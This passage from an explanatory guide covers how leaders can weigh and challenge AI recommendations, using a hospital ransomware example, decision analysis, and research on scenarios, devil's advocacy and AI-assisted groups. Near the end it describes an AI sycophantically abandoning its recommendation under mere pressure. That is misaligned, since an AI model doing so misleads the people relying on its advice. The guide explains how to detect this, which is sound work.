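|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut everything down | 21.6 | above 50% | 24 | 12 |
| Partial shutdown | 20.0 | 12.5% to 50% | 32 | 8 |
| Isolate the affected sites | 28.8 | below 12.5% | 60 | 36 |

*Regret* is how much more an option loses than the best option for what actually happened. If the attack is contained, isolation has the smallest loss, 8, so full shutdown has a regret of 12 and partial shutdown 4. If it is widespread, full shutdown has the smallest loss, 24, so isolation has a regret of 36 and partial shutdown 8. An option's maximum regret is the larger of its two regrets. Calculating it requires no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody trusts the 40% estimate.

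The AI had picked the better of two options, but a third was better than both. The new option also makes the probability estimate more important, because the nearest switch point is now at 50%, only 10 percentage points from the AI's estimate instead of 15.

The best option in the table depends on the measure used. Partial shutdown has the lowest expected loss and the lowest maximum regret, but full shutdown has the lowest worst loss. A network that could not survive a loss of more than 30 should probably choose full shutdown, despite its extra 1.6 in expected loss. The figures are all in dollars, and weighing them against harm to patients requires a value judgment that none of these calculations provides.

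The director can also calculate the value of knowing which attack she faces. If she knew, she would isolate the sites in one case and shut everything down in the other, for an expected loss of $14.4 million (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 24), which is $5.6 million less than with partial shutdown. She should therefore wait for an investigation only if the delay would cost less than $5.6 million. The limit is lower if the investigation might identify the wrong attack.

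### A recommendation, a ranking or evidence on every option

An AI system could tell the director what to do, which is quickest to read. It could instead rank the options, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Partial shutdown, full shutdown and isolation look evenly spaced when ranked first, second and third, but the gap between full shutdown and isolation is more than four times the gap between partial and full shutdown.

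A second suggestion may not help people notice that the first is wrong, either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers made them considerably more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it had got wrong.

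Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for a different design called *evaluative AI*. The system may narrow the options, but it doesn't recommend one. The user picks an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it, whatever likelihood the system assigns to that option. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the software highlights three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. It lists the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it.

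Miller mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, whereas experts work by forming a hunch and testing it. The paper cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. By that logic, a director who favours partial shutdown should first ask the AI for evidence against it.

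When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred an adviser who always gives an opinion to one who comments on their own ideas. This is weak evidence, because people can state a preference without making the effort that using such an adviser takes. Miller accepts that people may ignore the evidence the adviser provides, just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the extra effort as worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate and the decision maker has time. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) suggests tools that let people explore a problem, such as sliders that change a graph. For the hospital, a slider for the chance of a widespread attack would show the best option changing at 12.5% and 50%.

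The weak point of evaluative AI is that the software narrows the options. If it had filtered out partial shutdown, the director would never have seen evidence about it, and a shortlist can steer a decision as firmly as a recommendation. Miller concedes that the design doesn't help with values either.

### Experiments that withheld the recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared evaluative AI with ordinary recommendations. Their system measures the *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a sign is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

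weight = log [ *P*(sign if true) / *P*(sign if false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the hospital finds locked files at a distant clinic, which is three times as likely if the attack is widespread as if it is contained. That raises the chance of a widespread attack from 40% to 67%, and full shutdown becomes the best option. Then staff find the backup servers untouched, which is four times as likely if the attack is contained. The chance falls to 33%, and partial shutdown is best again. (This assumes that the two signs are independent apart from their link to the type of attack.)

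In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence on it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels, also without a prediction. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price |
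|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Evidence on every price gave the best overall score, and it took no longer. But testing with an AI that is wrong half the time favors any design that makes people follow the AI less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the extra rejections of good advice would cancel out the reduction in accepted errors once the AI was right about 76% of the time. Above that, the plain recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes, although accepting bad advice might still do more harm than rejecting good advice.

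Hiding the prediction also didn't stop people from making the same mistakes as the AI. The model predicts the price with the most evidence behind it, so readers who add up the evidence usually reach the same answer. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price and everyone chose it, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence.

In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people in Britain judged whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI, and the rest had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people without AI, and the difference was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence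 without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI, but they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

The measures come from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of real themes that people detect and *F* the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and let *Z* convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

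sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two cases apart, and the threshold is how much evidence a person demands. Suppose a security analyst recognises 60% of widespread attacks and wrongly reports 20% of contained ones as widespread. If her threshold fell by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment, while her sensitivity stayed the same, she would recognise 72% of widespread attacks but wrongly report 31% of contained ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of attack, her accuracy would hardly change, from 70% to 71%, but the hospital would shut down unnecessarily more often.

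Benk and Miller go a little too far in treating the lower threshold as a hidden bias. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and whether a lower threshold is worse depends on which mistake does more harm. It is safer to conclude that a recommendation can change the kind of mistake people make without changing how many they make. People who knew more about the task shifted just as much.

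The test closest to a real crisis points the other way. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Their odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high with an AI's summary and recommendation as with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI, but it was also not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation.

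The recommendation probably didn't produce the whole benefit. Most clinicians settled on their answers before it appeared, and even those early answers were more accurate in the recommendation condition (64%) than in the summary-only condition (55%), although the screens had shown the same information up to that point. The summary was also not evaluative AI, because it didn't set out evidence for and against each treatment. Still, the experiment gives a leader with minutes to decide no reason to hide a reasonably accurate recommendation, and the case for seeing the evidence first is stronger when she has hours.

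### Asking why the AI rejected another plan

In a contrastive explanation, the AI might tell the director that shutdown ranks above isolation because isolation would cost $60 million in a widespread attack. That is correct, but it leaves out the $12 million that isolation would save if the attack is contained. Miller objects that such explanations serve to persuade, because they give only reasons for the recommendation and against the other options. The director can correct for this by asking what advantages isolation has over shutdown. She can also ask the AI to compare two options it didn't recommend, such as isolation and partial shutdown.

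Sometimes the plan a reviewer wants isn't among the options because it's impossible under current conditions. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) propose a method for software that works out sequences of actions. It finds the smallest change to the planning problem that would make a plan of the desired kind possible, whereas earlier counterfactuals changed the plan.

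In one example, a delivery company has one driver and one truck. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver is at a coffee shop and can't walk there. No plan can work, so there is no plan to explain or change. The method finds that a plan would work if the driver started at the depot.

An *existential* counterfactual scenario changes the problem so that at least one workable plan has the property the user wants, while a *universal* one changes it so that every workable plan does. If the company wants the truck back at the depot at the end of the day, making the return trip possible is only an existential change, because the software could still choose a plan that leaves the truck elsewhere. Adding the return to the goal guarantees it, since every workable plan must then bring the truck back.

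The hospital director might ask what would have to change for the emergency department to keep its patient records during a full shutdown. The answer could be one clean server that staff can disconnect from the network, which she might obtain within the hour. She should then ask whether every plan would keep the records available with that change, because the software might choose one that doesn't. Gigante and colleagues show that finding such scenarios is often about as hard for a computer as making the original plan, but they don't test whether people decide better with them. The method also requires the problem to be written in a precise formal language. A chatbot will answer the same question in prose, but with no guarantee that the change is the smallest one needed or that it would work.

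### What scenario planning did before AI

Organisations used scenarios to test strategies long before AI could write them. *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) describes scenarios as "wind tunnels" for checking whether a strategy can withstand an uncertain environment. The aim is to find a robust strategy, one that does acceptably in every scenario, as partial shutdown does in the hospital example.

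The experimental evidence on scenarios is thin. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, cites Schoemaker's 1993 paper for the claim that scenarios counter overconfidence. That paper included two experiments on the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Students have little to lose from a bad strategy, so this result may not apply to a board.

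*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments in their own field. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They became more favourable towards an investment if it was useful in the scenario they worked with, and less favourable if it wasn't.

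*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes workshops on investment in transport infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades. Two to six days before the workshops, participants judged whether to invest in each infrastructure element without having seen any of the four scenarios. According to the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, their choices often changed dramatically after the scenarios, towards flexibility and long-term value, but their confidence stayed the same.

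People who changed their minds didn't necessarily decide better, since nobody could yet know which of these investments would pay off. But the findings do show that whoever writes the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision. A hospital board that reads only about a widespread attack will probably favour full shutdown, and its members may feel no less sure than if they had read both scenarios. Leaders therefore need to review an AI's choice of scenarios as carefully as its recommendation.

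### Scenarios written by AI

Foresight specialists already commonly use AI to develop scenarios, but evidence that it improves decisions is much harder to find. UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* cites a survey of 167 specialists by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, which found that 63% used AI for this purpose.

In a small case study, Wu compared a traditional four-hour scenario workshop with one in which Google's Gemini helped structure the discussion and write the scenarios. Ten managers at one Taiwanese company worked with whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 managers at two other companies used the AI.

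| | Traditional (one company) | With AI (average of two companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces identified | 14 | 25.5 |
| Final scenarios | 3 | 3 |
| Strategic options | 7 | 12.5 |
| "An efficient use of our time" (out of 5) | 3.40 | 4.41 |

The managers with AI produced more options, but that comparison is between one workshop and two others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It may also be due to differences between the companies. Participants rated the quality of their own decisions, so the higher ratings with AI could reflect how pleasant the workshop was.

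Ross and Ross (2026) replace the human panel with a simulated one in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. The paper is a proof of concept and has not been peer reviewed. One Gemini model played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, gave each three possible states, and scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another. A scenario combines one state from each factor, and it counts as consistent if no factor has another state that the rest of the scenario supports more. There are over 14 million possible combinations, so software has to find the consistent ones.

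The method leaves an unusually complete record, with more than 250,000 words of discussion that a reviewer can search. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one, and the five experts' opinions aren't independent because one model plays them all. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert instead.

Researchers at UNSW Business School base their advice on seven runs of an executive course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. They recommend testing AI scenarios for relevance and then adjusting them. They also suggest rating each scenario from one to five on its probability, effect on the business, urgency and disruption of the strategy, then adding up the scores. Adding is a doubtful way to combine probability with damage, because a nearly impossible catastrophe (1 + 5) scores the same as a nearly certain nuisance (5 + 1) if the other two ratings are equal.

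### How a comparison can mislead

The consultancy McKinsey thinks scenario planning can suffer from the biases it is supposed to cure, including anchoring and overconfidence. It also warns that people new to the method get lost in the details of a sensitivity analysis without asking whether they are testing the uncertainties that matter most. A neat table of options and scenarios can have several flaws, most of which take only a few minutes to check for.

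An AI can make its preferred option look good by comparing it only with weak alternatives. If it had compared full shutdown only with doing nothing, which would lose 30 or 90 depending on the scenario, shutdown would have had a much lower loss in both columns and the director would have learned nothing. For each alternative, she should ask how likely a widespread attack would have to be for it to be the best option. If it would not be best at any probability, staff should improve it or find a stronger one.

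Rankings by maximum regret need a further check because adding an option can change the order of the others. Suppose staff add the option of moving all patients to other hospitals, with a loss of 30 if the attack is contained and 18 if it is widespread. At a 40% chance of a widespread attack, this option has an expected loss of 25.2, so nobody would choose it on that basis. But it reduces the lowest possible loss in a widespread attack from 24 to 18, which raises the maximum regret of partial shutdown from 8 to 14. Full shutdown stays at 12 and now has the lowest maximum regret, although the losses for both shutdown options are unchanged. Staff can repeat the calculation, leaving out one option at a time, and tell the leader if the option with the lowest maximum regret changes.

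Scenarios that look varied can all rest on the same assumption. Both columns of the hospital table depend on the backups working. To find such assumptions, staff can list what is true in every scenario, ask which item would do the most damage if it were false, and add a scenario where that item is false. Suppose that with ruined backups, full shutdown would cost 45 and partial shutdown 75. About a 5% chance of ruined backups would then cancel out the advantage of partial shutdown.

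The person who makes this list should have different knowledge from the AI, and here the engineer who runs the backups is the obvious choice. Ross and Ross stress-test their scenarios by randomly changing the scores between factors, but this isn't a substitute for that person's knowledge because it can't reveal a factor the model never listed.

Vivid detail makes a scenario feel more likely, but each added detail can only lower its probability. Suppose the AI describes a widespread attack in which the drug pumps on the children's ward fail and the attackers publish patients' records. If a widespread attack has a 40% chance, the pumps would fail in one such attack in ten, and the attackers would publish records in half of those cases, the whole scenario has a 2% chance.

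UNSW Business School reports that a manufacturer used AI to turn bland supply-chain forecasts into a vivid story of a year-long blockade, which finally persuaded its executives to invest in local suppliers. The investment may have been wise, but the story's vividness was not evidence that a blockade was coming, especially as the researchers treat tone as something users can adjust. Leaders can test a story's influence by asking people to estimate the scenario's probability from a one-line description and again after reading the full story. If the estimate rises and nobody can point to a new fact, the leader should use the first estimate.

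AI can easily produce more options than anyone can compare. Twelve options across four scenarios give 48 results and 66 pairs of options. Staff can remove any option that wouldn't be the best under any plausible probabilities for the scenarios, unless it protects against a loss the organisation couldn't survive. They can keep a list of what they removed so that others can object. Then they can ask the leader to say, without looking at the paper, when each remaining option would be the right one, and shorten the list further if she can't.

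## Challenging and refining the recommendation

A table of options and scenarios contains only objections that somebody has already thought of, so a leader needs a person or system to argue against a recommendation before accepting it.

### Four sources of objections

Suppose the AI now recommends the partial shutdown to the hospital director. She could look for objections in four places.

| Source | Procedure | Cost | Why it may fail |
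|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Open a new session, attach the file, and ask for the strongest case that partial shutdown will fail | Minutes | It has the same training and the same file, so it can miss the same things |
| A second model | Give another developer's model the file without the first model's answer, then compare the two | Minutes, plus permission to share the file | Models often make the same mistakes |
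| Colleagues | Have each person write down a view before hearing the director's, then discuss the differences | An hour or more for several people | They may defer to her, or may all have read the same AI paper |
| An assigned dissenter | Tell one person to argue against the plan, with access to the raw evidence | Half a day for one person, and some goodwill | The others know that the dissenter is playing a part |

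A second model adds less the more its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose two models each pick the wrong one of two options 20% of the time, so that each makes 20 errors in 100 decisions. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will pick the right option in 16 of the 20 cases the first gets wrong, and when the two agree they will be right 94% of the time. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, it will pick the right option in only 10 of those cases, and when the two agree they will be right 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues found similar mistakes in forecasts by three developers' models, which suggests that the overlap can be large.

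In both cases, the second model also rejects as many right recommendations as wrong ones. A disagreement between equally good models therefore shows the director what to check, but not which model is wrong.

People such as the engineer who runs the backups may know things that are not in the file, but consulting them takes more time than consulting the models. It makes sense to use the models first and then ask people the questions that remain.

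### Assigned dissent before AI

Organisations have long used two formal ways to create disagreement. In *devil's advocacy*, a person or small team criticises a plan without having to offer another. In *dialectical inquiry*, a second team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group then debates both. A devil's advocate at the hospital would list the ways a partial shutdown could fail. A team using dialectical inquiry might assume that the attackers already control the backups and work out the best plan on that basis.

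Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus in a 1986 laboratory study of groups working on a business strategy. Both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. This is a drawback of the two methods for a leader who needs the same people to carry out the plan.

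Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that decisions were better after a devil's advocate's critique than after unchallenged expert advice, while the evidence on dialectical inquiry was inconclusive. A leader who reads an AI's recommendation alone gets something close to unchallenged expert advice. A critique also takes much less work than a complete rival plan, so it is the better choice when time is short.

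Dissent works best when it comes from somebody who believes it, according to the research review in Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. The review also notes that people who only play the part may worry about whether the group will still accept them. A leader should therefore first ask whether anybody really disagrees, and assign the role only if nobody does. The review suggests that a devil's advocate does more good by asking open, critical questions than by declaring the opposite opinion.

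### AI as the dissenter

The main argument for giving a chatbot the role is that it has no career to protect and doesn't need anyone's acceptance. Chiang and colleagues tested the idea with groups recruited online, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from an AI system. The group discussed the case, members could change their predictions, and the majority decided. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the AI's training data. Its predictions were correct for 66% of defendants overall, but for only 48% of Black defendants with few earlier crimes.

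A separate language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate in four versions. It challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

The version of the AI dissenter that argued against the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion significantly improved appropriate reliance. The version that argued against the majority made no clear difference, perhaps because a majority that has already rejected the AI's wrong prediction doesn't need to be challenged. An AI dissenter should therefore challenge the recommendation, whether or not the group agrees with it.

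The improvement came mainly from defendants who resembled those in the AI's training data. There was no clear improvement for the defendants on whom the AI did worst. A crisis is likely to be more like those cases, because the training data may contain nothing similar.

One version of the challenge led to the best group performance, but the groups that used it rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A leader who asks her team whether the challenge was useful may therefore drop the version that worked.

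Having a committee review AI advice is not enough to ensure that the advice is challenged. In earlier work, Chiang and colleagues found that groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows, so a fact that only one member knows may never come up. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help with that problem.

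In their experiment, 138 groups of three strangers chose the best of three candidates for an academic job by text chat. Each person held some facts that the others lacked, and nobody could be certain of the right candidate from their own facts alone. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise what people had said, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for a neglected candidate when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It wasn't given the candidates' ratings or told who was best.

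All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%). With AI, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57%), whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups that shared one facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

The result is encouraging, but it is unclear what produced it. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, and the AI also made unanimous votes much more common. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last member to join two who were already right. The experiment also tested the summaries, encouragement and counterarguments together, so it can't show what the devil's advocacy contributed.

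Still, as in the task, the hospital's engineer, head nurse and lawyer would each come to a crisis meeting knowing something the others don't. An AI that asks quiet people what they know can be useful even if it is wrong about the attack. But it reads whatever people type, so confidential facts would still reach it.

Junior staff have particular reasons to keep quiet. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping a low-ranking member who disagreed with a powerful majority. When GPT-4o produced its own counterarguments, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere better. Participants often felt less safe and less satisfied when the junior member sent objections privately and the AI presented them as its own. In a small meeting, people can perhaps guess whose objection it is, so a leader shouldn't rely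 on this method to protect her staff.

A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw no point in spending energy on the AI if the outcome would be the same. The study also offers the hypothesis that too much challenge could overload a group and make it stop using the tool. One round of serious objections from the AI while the decision is still open is probably more useful than continuous objections.

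### ChatGPT compared with colleagues

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a choice between consulting a chatbot and consulting colleagues. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast where it would be in a month. Some then discussed the question in small groups of peers, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anybody. Everyone then made a second forecast.

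Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that people who had used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11 and became less accurate. People who had talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups gave fewer.

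Nearly 300 people made these forecasts, but they all forecast the same share over the same month, so either group could have been more accurate by luck. The invented figures below apply the two reported shifts to people who start with a forecast of $140.

| Price a month later | Error of the first forecast | Error after ChatGPT ($145.11) | Error after discussion ($137.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $135 | $5.00 | $10.11 | $2.80 |
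| $150 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

People behave the same way in both rows, but in the second row ChatGPT appears to have helped and discussion appears to have hurt. The finding about accuracy therefore adds little to the finding about optimism. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the experiment might have supported the opposite conclusion.

Neither group reconsidered its forecasts alone and without advice, so we can't tell how much the forecasts would have changed anyway. The people who consulted ChatGPT also worked in isolation, which may have made them bolder regardless of what the chatbot wrote. A tougher comparison would be a forecast of no change in price, which takes no skill to make and is hard to beat over a month.

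The upward shift is more believable, because Chen and colleagues found the same excessive optimism across many stocks. The decimals are weaker evidence of confidence, since somebody can copy $152.37 from a chatbot without feeling sure of it. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no current market data, an important limitation that today's models with web search don't have.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human discussion, which Çelebi describes as getting an assessment from the AI and then having a team debate it. The advice is sensible, but no group in the experiment used both AI and discussion. To avoid anchoring on the AI's forecast, team members should write down their own before they read it.

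### Aristotle, a system built for strategy

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, built a system called Aristotle that gives the user's reasoning a fixed structure, whereas an ordinary chatbot leaves the user to decide what to challenge. Aristotle treats a strategy as a theory about causes. For example, a plan to cut food waste in restaurants might assume that better predictions reduce overordering, that less overordering reduces waste, and that less waste raises profits. Any of these three claims could be false, so a reviewer can challenge each one without having to judge the plan as a whole.

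The full system has ten AI assistants and a coordinating program that decides which should respond. Two assistants help the user state the problem. Four develop theories, draw their causal links as a diagram and check the logic. The other four assign probabilities to the links, estimate a theory's value, test its assumptions and compare it with rival theories.

Camuffo and colleagues tested a much smaller version in December 2024. It had one assistant that generated theories, one that explained and coached, and a coordinator that chose between them. It had no assistants for testing assumptions or comparing theories, so the experiment provides more evidence on helping people build a strategy than on helping them challenge one.

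The study recruited 976 managers online. After a three-minute video on strategy as causal theory, each wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then revised the plan alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Both chat windows were labeled Aristotle, so higher expectations of a special tool couldn't explain a difference between the two AI groups. Two experts scored every plan before and after revision without knowing what help its author had received.

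The table shows how much more each measure rose for managers who revised with AI than for those who revised alone. An asterisk marks differences that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Managers and tool | Own estimate of success (points) | Own confidence (1 to 7) | Experts' score for quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.21* | +0.26* |
| All, Aristotle | +3.3* | +0.23* | −0.03 |
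| Ten or more years as a manager, GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Ten or more years as a manager, Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39* | +0.42* |
| PhD, GPT-4o | +4.7* | +0.12 | +0.55 |
| PhD, Aristotle | +8.4* | −0.06 | +0.16 |

On average, the ordinary chatbot did better than Aristotle. Managers who used Aristotle became more optimistic without writing better plans, except for those with long experience. People with PhDs who used Aristotle became the most optimistic, but their plans were not clearly better.

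The records of what people typed suggest a possible reason. Among PhD holders, 64% of those with Aristotle stopped after one question, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o. PhD holders also often handed Aristotle the whole task, while experienced managers more often asked it to evaluate or improve ideas they already had. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that highly educated users may have mistaken familiar causal language for confirmation, or made less effort because the output sounded plausible. An experienced manager can compare an AI's theory with companies she has run, which probably makes it easier to see what to ask next.

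The paper overstates the contrast between the two groups. It says the experienced managers improved without inflated confidence, but their confidence rose more than anyone else's in the table. It would be fairer to say that their confidence and the quality of their plans rose together. Among the PhD holders who used Aristotle, the estimate of success rose but the confidence rating didn't.

The pattern could also be partly luck. Only 184 participants had ten years of managerial experience and only 113 had PhDs, and each group was split across three conditions. The analyses of these two groups contain 32 comparisons between an AI tool and working alone, so chance would produce one or two apparently significant results even if neither tool had any effect. The experienced managers' gain in quality was only just statistically significant. "Quality" here means the opinion of two experts, because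 nobody built the companies. Camuffo and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem was fairly simple.

The managers who worked alone raised their estimates of success by 5 points after only revising their plans. The average participant had started with an estimate of 63%, which seems very optimistic for a new company with such an ambitious target. Revising one's own plan is apparently a poor substitute for having it challenged, and an AI that helps develop the plan can make the optimism worse.

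In *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, Camuffo (2025) registered a further trial with an easier and a harder problem, which could show whether Aristotle's structure helps more when the problem is difficult. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers describe trials in advance, lists a more realistic test in which at least 400 managers from medical technology and biotech companies are to judge a real acquisition involving the biotech company Biogen. Some will have only web search, while others will also have either ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 or Aristotle.

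The trial was due to finish collecting answers on 31 May 2026. Its most important result will come from comparing the managers' probabilities with how the acquired business does on seven three-year objectives set by Biogen's board, and those outcomes won't be known before the last quarter of 2028. The researchers also plan an earlier comparison with the movement of Biogen's share price around the announcement, but that movement reflects investors' expectations of the deal, which can be wrong.

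In April 2026, the researchers reversed their prediction that Aristotle, which offers a structured challenge, would do better than ChatGPT. They now expect ChatGPT to do better because they think 90% of the people assigned to it will use it, compared with only 80% of those assigned to Aristotle. The trial also shares a weakness with the Nvidia experiment, since every manager judges the same deal. If the acquisition succeeds, the tool that made people more optimistic will probably look better calibrated, even if it didn't improve their reasoning.

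### Pooling many AI judgements

Staff can also challenge an AI's judgement by asking for it many times and pooling the answers. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI rankings of business models with those of human experts. According to Camuffo and colleagues' summary, single AI evaluations could be erratic and biased, but pooled evaluations were reliable. In the original study, "reliable" meant that the pooled rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

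The Aristotle experiment gives a second, less favorable comparison. Two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored every plan ten times each, and the researchers averaged the scores. For the first drafts, these averages had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' scores, so plans that the experts rated highly generally got high AI scores too. But when the researchers sorted the plans into three bands, agreement between the AI and the experts was only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooled AI scores may therefore be good enough to separate strong options from weak ones in a long list, but they are poor at deciding between two close options.

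Averaging also removes only part of the error. Let *r* be the typical random error of one AI judgement, *s* the error that all the judgements share, and *n* the number of judgements. The typical error of the average is then

√(*s*² + *r*² / *n*)

Suppose an AI scores options out of 100, with a random error of 10 points and an error of 6 points shared by all its judgements. One judgement will typically be off by 11.7 points and the average of 25 by 6.3. The average of a thousand would still be off by about 6. Using several models and differently worded questions reduces the shared error only if their biases differ.

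### An objection that changes the option

A leader with a good objection will often take it back to the AI and ask for a better plan. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which such conversations led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did, and other research in which they led people to rely on an AI that was wrong. The leader can judge which is happening by following what her objection changes. Here is an invented conversation about the ransomware attack.

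The AI has recommended the partial shutdown, which keeps emergency and intensive care connected. The director writes, "The drug pumps in intensive care get their doses from the pharmacy server, and that server shares a network with the infected billing office. Does the plan still work?"

The AI answers that it had assumed the pharmacy had a separate network. Because it has none, the AI raises its estimate of the loss from a partial shutdown in a widespread attack from $32 million to $47 million. This raises the plan's expected loss from $20.0 million to $26.0 million, more than the $21.6 million for a full shutdown. The AI suggests a new option, in which emergency care stays connected but intensive care goes offline and uses paper drug charts. It estimates that this option would lose $15 million if the attack is contained and $28 million if it is widespread, for an expected loss of $20.2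 million.

The director asks, "What would make that a mistake?" The AI replies that the option only works if enough nurses on duty tonight can work from paper charts, and that the file has no information about this. It adds that a full shutdown would be better if the chance of a widespread attack were above 56%. The director phones the head nurse.

Her objection contained a fact that contradicted an assumption. Correcting the assumption changed an estimate, which changed which option was best. She can and should check each step, because the new loss estimates are still the AI's guesses. She also asked what could be wrong with the new option, which leaders easily forget to do once an AI has accepted their point.

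Suppose instead that she had written only, "I'm not comfortable with this, and I think the board would rather shut everything down." If the AI replies that she is right and that a full shutdown is more responsible, it is being sycophantic, because the partial shutdown is still better by its own estimates, which haven't changed. Sycophancy is harder to notice here than in a first answer because the new recommendation looks like the result of a debate.

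Several other signs suggest that a model has given way. Its new reasons may repeat the director's in different words. It may stop mentioning the disadvantages of a full shutdown that it raised ten minutes earlier, without explaining why they no longer matter. It may also agree just as readily if she changes her mind and argues for the partial shutdown again.

Staff can test for this by starting 20 new sessions with the same file and recommendation. In ten of them they raise the fact about the pharmacy server, and in the other ten they write only that several people have doubts. If the AI drops the partial shutdown in nine of the first ten sessions but only one of the second ten, it is responding to the fact. If the counts are nine and eight, it is mostly responding to being contradicted, and the director can learn very little from its change of mind.

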